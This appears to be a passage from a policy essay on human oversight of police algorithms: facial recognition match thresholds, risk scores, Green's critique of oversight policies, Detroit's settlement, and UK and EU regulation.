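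Since February 2025, the Act has banned using AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime, and no human check can make that use lawful. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. It also generally does not cover maps that forecast crime by place. The word "solely" makes the boundary uncertain, because a force might argue that a custody officer's opinion takes a tool like HART outside the ban. The officer's involvement would then again determine whether the designers' choices escape scrutiny.

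Most of the duties are not yet in force. The EU has postponed those for high-risk uses such as policing until 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. Until the policing duties apply, European police forces can buy and use tools without the oversight measures and accuracy information that Articles 13 and 14 will require.

### Washington State's definition

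Washington State is unusual in defining "meaningful human review" in law. Its 2020 law on government use of facial recognition requires such review for decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, including in criminal justice. The law defines it as review or oversight by one or more people who have had the training the law prescribes and have the authority to change the decision. The training must cover what the software can and cannot do and how to interpret its results.

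This definition would be weak on its own because it doesn't mention time, independent evidence or willingness to disagree. A trained official who approved 200 matches an hour might satisfy it. But other parts of the law apply before any official sees a match. An agency must publish a report that includes the rate of false matches and explains how it will deal with error rates above 1%. It must also test the software in operational conditions before using it for these decisions. The vendor must let outsiders test the software for unfair differences between groups and, if they find any, produce a plan to reduce them.

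The law also forbids police to use a face match as the sole basis for probable cause, the American standard for an arrest. Police should therefore need other evidence, but the law doesn't require that evidence to be independent of the software. If a court accepted an officer's own comparison of the same two faces as additional evidence, police could make an arrest like Choudhury's without breaking the rule.

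## Ways to review the designers' choices themselves

Washington law requires agencies to test face recognition software before relying on it, but still depends on a trained official to protect people in each case. Green would not rely on that official without evidence that the arrangement works. In his 2022 survey of oversight policies, he argues that governments should place the burden of proof on the people who choose a tool, not on the person who receives its output.

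### Green's two flaws

Green collected 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on American risk scores. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that an official keeps discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green first argues that people can't do what these policies ask. Restricting solely automated decisions has little effect on public agencies, where a person usually makes the final decision already. Discretion helps only if officials can tell good advice from bad, and Green cites many experiments in which people could not. He also doubts the features usually thought to make human involvement meaningful, because overrides often make decisions worse and explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.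 Agencies also ask staff to check the predictions of a tool that was adopted because it predicts better than they do.

The second flaw is that the promise of oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it can never change a sentence, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to do so.

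Oversight policies also shift blame from the people who choose an algorithm to the people who use it. After Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, Detroit's police chief blamed the investigation rather than the facial recognition software. Green accepts that the investigation was poor, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they had chosen to use software known to be less accurate on Black faces in a largely Black city.

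Green overstates the first flaw. He gives only half a sentence to the Allegheny call workers who caught many of their tool's errors. He also says that no policy defines meaningful oversight, although Washington's law gives a thin definition. The second flaw is harder to answer because even a reviewer who caught every false match could not decide whether police should be scanning the crowd at all.

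### Approval before use

Green's alternative has two stages. In the first, an agency that wants to use a tool for high-stakes decisions would have to justify it in writing. Green would forbid some uses, including facial recognition and predictive policing, however accurate the tool was. For other tools, the agency would ask how much discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous, open testing supports the tool.

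| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | Mainly people, with the tool only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **More trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly people, with the tool only where research shows a benefit |

Whether two photographs show the same man has one right answer, so without Green's ban an accurate face-matching tool might belong in the bottom left. Deciding whether to arrest him requires discretion, so an agency has to say which decision the tool is for. The ban rests on arguments about surveillance and injustice that evidence about reviewers can't settle, and a reader can reject the ban and still accept the rest of the procedure.

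The agency would also have to show that people can work with the tool. It would test this with members of the public first, then with practitioners, and keep monitoring once the tool was in use. Everyone would assume that human oversight did not work unless the evidence showed otherwise.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and needs approval from the public or an elected body. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have needed the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology. The council discusses each proposal at a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and explains how it responded to them.

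All this would be expensive. London's live cameras produced ten false alerts in a year. At that rate, a force that waited for mistakes to occur on their own would need about ten years to collect 100. A faster trial would have to plant false matches among the real ones and take officers away from other work. For software that every force uses, one national trial would cost little per search, but a small force could not afford its own trial for every product.

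Such a review would also be slow. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), a consultation on facial recognition law, promised a response within 12 weeks, but the response came nearly 38 weeks after the consultation closed. Delaying the introduction of a good tool harms the people it would have protected. When a tool is already in use, delay keeps it running, as happened with the biased software in the national police database throughout the consultation.

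The public may not know enough to judge a tool. The consultation drew 13,845 responses, and Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* describes their main concerns as privacy and proportionality. Few people could say whether 0.80 or 0.85 is the better similarity threshold, but many more could say how many innocent people the police may reasonably stop to find one more suspect, and experts could work out the threshold from that. Green admits that nobody has yet worked out how to involve the public properly.

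Institutions can also choose badly. The police chiefs who restored a threshold they knew to be biased were acting as a national body, and a council that approved a poor tool might give it more legitimacy than an officer's signature could. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner who became a director of the facial recognition company Facewatch, warns in Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory* that having a regulator guarantees nothing. Green's procedure can't prevent bad decisions, but it would put the reasons for them in writing before officers came to depend on the tool.

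### Publishing the choice and the uncertainty

Several smaller remedies don't require Green's whole procedure. A force could reveal the value choice hidden in its threshold by publishing the threshold with the false alerts and misses it expects at that setting and at the settings on either side. It could then say, for example, that it regards missing a wanted person as 20 times as bad as a false alert. The Metropolitan Police already publishes its threshold of 0.64, but the public can't tell from that number alone how the force weighs the two errors.

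No trial seems to have compared forces that state a ratio with forces that don't, so the case for stating one rests on reasoning. Managers might also choose the threshold first and then write a ratio to fit it. Even then, critics could argue with the ratio, which is difficult when it is unstated.

Showing error rates beside each alert would address the hidden uncertainty, but the evidence for this is indirect and not wholly encouraging. Green cites research in which people got worse at detecting a model's mistakes when it was made more transparent. That result may not apply here, because a record of past alerts differs from an explanation of how the software works. But a near-perfect record could also encourage learned carelessness. Such carelessness does little harm before a short conversation but could do a lot before an arrest, so the screen should also list what the officer still has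 to check.

Disclosure to the defence lets someone with time study how uncertain an algorithm's result is. American courts have differed on how much a defendant may see. Willie Allen Lynch was convicted in Jacksonville of selling $50 worth of crack cocaine after a face recognition search listed him among the possible matches. In 2018 a Florida appeal court rejected his complaint that he had not received the other photographs, because he could not show that they would have helped him, though he could hardly have shown this without seeing them. In 2023 a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to disclose information about the software used in Francisco Arteaga's case, including its error rates.

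The New Jersey approach gives defence experts something to test, but it helps only people whom prosecutors have charged. It would not have helped Choudhury during his night in custody.

### Making the reviewer less dependent on the software

Stewart and Kukucka recommend safeguards such as hiding scores and including a few candidates who could not be guilty. These safeguards would be easier to keep if two people split each face search. One would run it, and the other would compare the faces without knowing which ones the software had chosen.

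Green reports that people can work better with an algorithm when they make a provisional decision before seeing its advice. The studies he cites concern other kinds of decisions, but they support the same principle, as do the experiments in which a label changed how people saw two faces.

Forces could also make better use of the reviewers they have. Mike Neville, a former detective who trains "super-recognisers" (people with an exceptional memory for faces), told the New Statesman that Thames Valley Police had about 40 of them but consulted none before Choudhury's arrest. Neville has an interest in promoting their work, but asking one of them would have taken little effort.

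Better interfaces may also help, within limits. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and lonely, and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything.

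The researchers then made six changes to the screen. A filter let the tutors concentrate on particular conversations, which made the work more stimulating, and a way to share examples gave them a sense of community. But they still doubted that their work mattered. The lecturer used their combined feedback to update the assistant only once, so the screen could not have shown them a steady effect. The study involved only eight tutors, and none of them was making decisions about arrests. Still, police reviewers are in a similar position if they never learn what happened to the people they rejected or passed on. A force could tell them what happened, and could change a threshold or remove a bad photograph when they report a problem.

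### Detroit after the settlement

Corroboration rules limit the harm when a reviewer defers to the software. Detroit has had one since 2019. According to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, the policy restricted searches to suspected violent crimes and home invasions, and did not allow an arrest based only on a facial recognition match. Police still arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, because a line-up built around the match gave them additional evidence.

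The settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 closed that gap. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face-search match and a line-up that follows directly from it. They also need independent and reliable evidence linking a face-search suspect to the crime before they put that person in a line-up. The department agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit the cases since 2017 in which it had used a face search to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

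Detroit police made 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. All nine searches in 2025 were for Black men or boys, and one produced a lead.

Detectives nearly stopped searching under the new rules, which suggests that the rules did not mainly improve review. Better review would have let detectives keep searching and throw out more of the bad leads. Some of the drop may be sensible, because a search is worth less to a detective who must find independent evidence anyway. Publicity and the fear of another lawsuit probably contributed, and searches had begun to fall before the settlement. Even a year without a wrongful arrest would prove little, because at the 2023 rate of one known wrongful arrest in 100 searches, nine searches would produce one only about 9% of the time.

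So the figures are better evidence that police rarely use the technology than that review has improved. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police oversight board, welcomes the low numbers and wants the technology kept as a last resort. Using it rarely protects people from false matches, but it can also leave crimes unsolved.

Detroit made 91 fewer searches in 2025 than in 2023. If one in nine of those would have produced a lead, the city lost about ten leads. That rate is based on only nine searches, so the loss could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to more than 40. Some of those leads would have been wrong, and detectives may have solved some of the crimes another way. But Detroit reserves the technology for serious offences, so even a few correct leads would matter.

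Figures that Neville obtained from the Metropolitan Police suggest how many identifications a heavier user could lose. In the year to March 2025, the force received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects and identified 10,431 of them, 2,126 through software. If nobody had recognised those 2,126 people by other means, the share identified would have fallen from 59% to 47%. That is the largest possible loss, and some of the lost identifications may have been mistaken or led to no conviction.

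### Committees and auditors

West Midlands Police and the local police and crime commissioner set up a data ethics committee in 2019, with Marion Oswald as its first chair. Its members, who come from outside the force, examine proposed tools before officers use them and publish their advice. In 2020 they considered a tool for predicting who would commit serious violence for the first time. Its developers had found a coding error that made the tool look far more accurate than it was, and the committee unanimously refused to support developing it further in that form.

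An officer who received one of the tool's scores could not have discovered that error. The committee saw the definitions and test results, and could object before the tool had harmed anyone. But it only advises, so the chief constable can overrule it. Other forces don't have to set up a similar committee. The government also plans to abolish the office of police and crime commissioner, one of the two offices the committee serves.

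The data protection regulator, the ICO, has legal powers and can look across several police forces. Its *Facial recognition in policing*, published in August 2026, summarises five audits of South Wales and Gwent, Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. The auditors made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. Forces generally complied better when using live cameras than when searching stored images. Urgent problems included unclear senior responsibility, poor records, and weak checks on accuracy and bias.

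These are faults in the designers' work, so the audits examined the right thing. But the forces had consented to the audits, and a force can accept a recommendation without carrying it out. An auditor who finds that a force failed to test for bias may also not say how many false matches the force should tolerate. The ICO says it is monitoring harm from incorrect matches in the national database and may take further action.

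### Britain's planned law

According to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026), the present rules do not give the police enough confidence to use facial recognition, or the public enough confidence that the police use it responsibly. The government broadly agrees, and says in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that it intends to create specific statutory powers and duties and a single independent oversight body.

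The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that police technologies will need rigorous independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. Ministers will write a statutory code of practice in consultation with the new regulator. In extreme cases, the regulator could seek a court injunction to stop a force using a technology.

By 17 November the government had not put the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain these measures, before Parliament. It is still open whether the law will control match thresholds, and the November announcement mentions no limit on them. The 2025 consultation discusses sharing "threshold setting" between Parliament, ministers, regulators and police, but it uses the phrase to mean deciding how serious a harm must be before police may use the technology. The consultation also suggested letting the new body set standards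 for scientific validity, which could cover error rates and perhaps match thresholds.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asks who will judge whether each technology works, how national technical standards will emerge and whether the new body will have enough money. Until ministers answer these questions, a police force could satisfy the bias test and still choose a threshold that produces many false matches in every demographic group.

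Parliament would be unwise to write a setting such as 0.64 into an Act, because the same number means something else in another company's software. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, recommends putting general rules and key safeguards in the Act and details in secondary legislation that ministers can update. Under this approach, the Act could require a public limit on false matches, and the regulator could approve the setting that meets it for each product. Big Brother Watch objects that the codes of practice now on offer provide little accountability when police break them, so the limit's effectiveness would depend heavily on whether it is binding.

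The law may also leave out many decision-support tools. The consultation covered technologies that recognise faces, movements or objects. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants the law to cover profiling tools too, and to apply to every public body that enforces the law. If profiling tools are left out, the regulator might check a camera's error rate but have no authority over a score like the one Durham's custody officers received.

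The Home Office plans to use live facial recognition for general immigration enforcement. Watchlists could include people who have overstayed a visa, which Biometric Update describes as a civil matter. Webster told the news organisation Liberty Investigates that nobody had consulted him and that this use was outside his remit. An officer at a station can reject a false match but has no say in whether overstayers belong on the list.

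### The police case for flexibility

Police need some freedom to change settings because the harm from a mistake varies from case to case. Suppose a child has been kidnapped and officers think that missing the kidnapper would be 100 times as bad as briefly questioning the wrong person. Under the decision rule, they should follow up any match with more than about a 1% chance of being right. A national limit designed for shoplifting could hide such matches from them.

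The Home Office also points to results from a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. The cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and the Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before. Without figures from similar places that had no cameras, nobody can say how much of the fall the cameras caused. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* also notes that the government has said it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live facial recognition. A regulator would need such a record to judge how many arrests and convictions a stricter threshold would lose.

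Flexibility also costs money. Ministers complain that police forces in England and Wales buy technology in 43 different ways, and want to buy facial recognition centrally. Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition procurement under scrutiny in UK policing inquiry* reports that Parliament's Home Affairs Committee is examining how to balance national direction against local freedom and will take evidence until 3 February 2027. If forces shared one product, a regulator could test it once and publish the results for all of them, but a bad default would also affect every force.

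As a compromise, forces could handle thresholds the way they already handle live camera deployments. A superintendent normally has to authorise a deployment, but an inspector can do so when a life is in danger, and a superintendent must then approve it or stop it. Similarly, forces could publish a default threshold and let an inspector use a lower one in an emergency, which the inspector would have to record. Police could then use the lower threshold in a kidnapping without applying it to every burglary search in the country, as police chiefs did in 2024.
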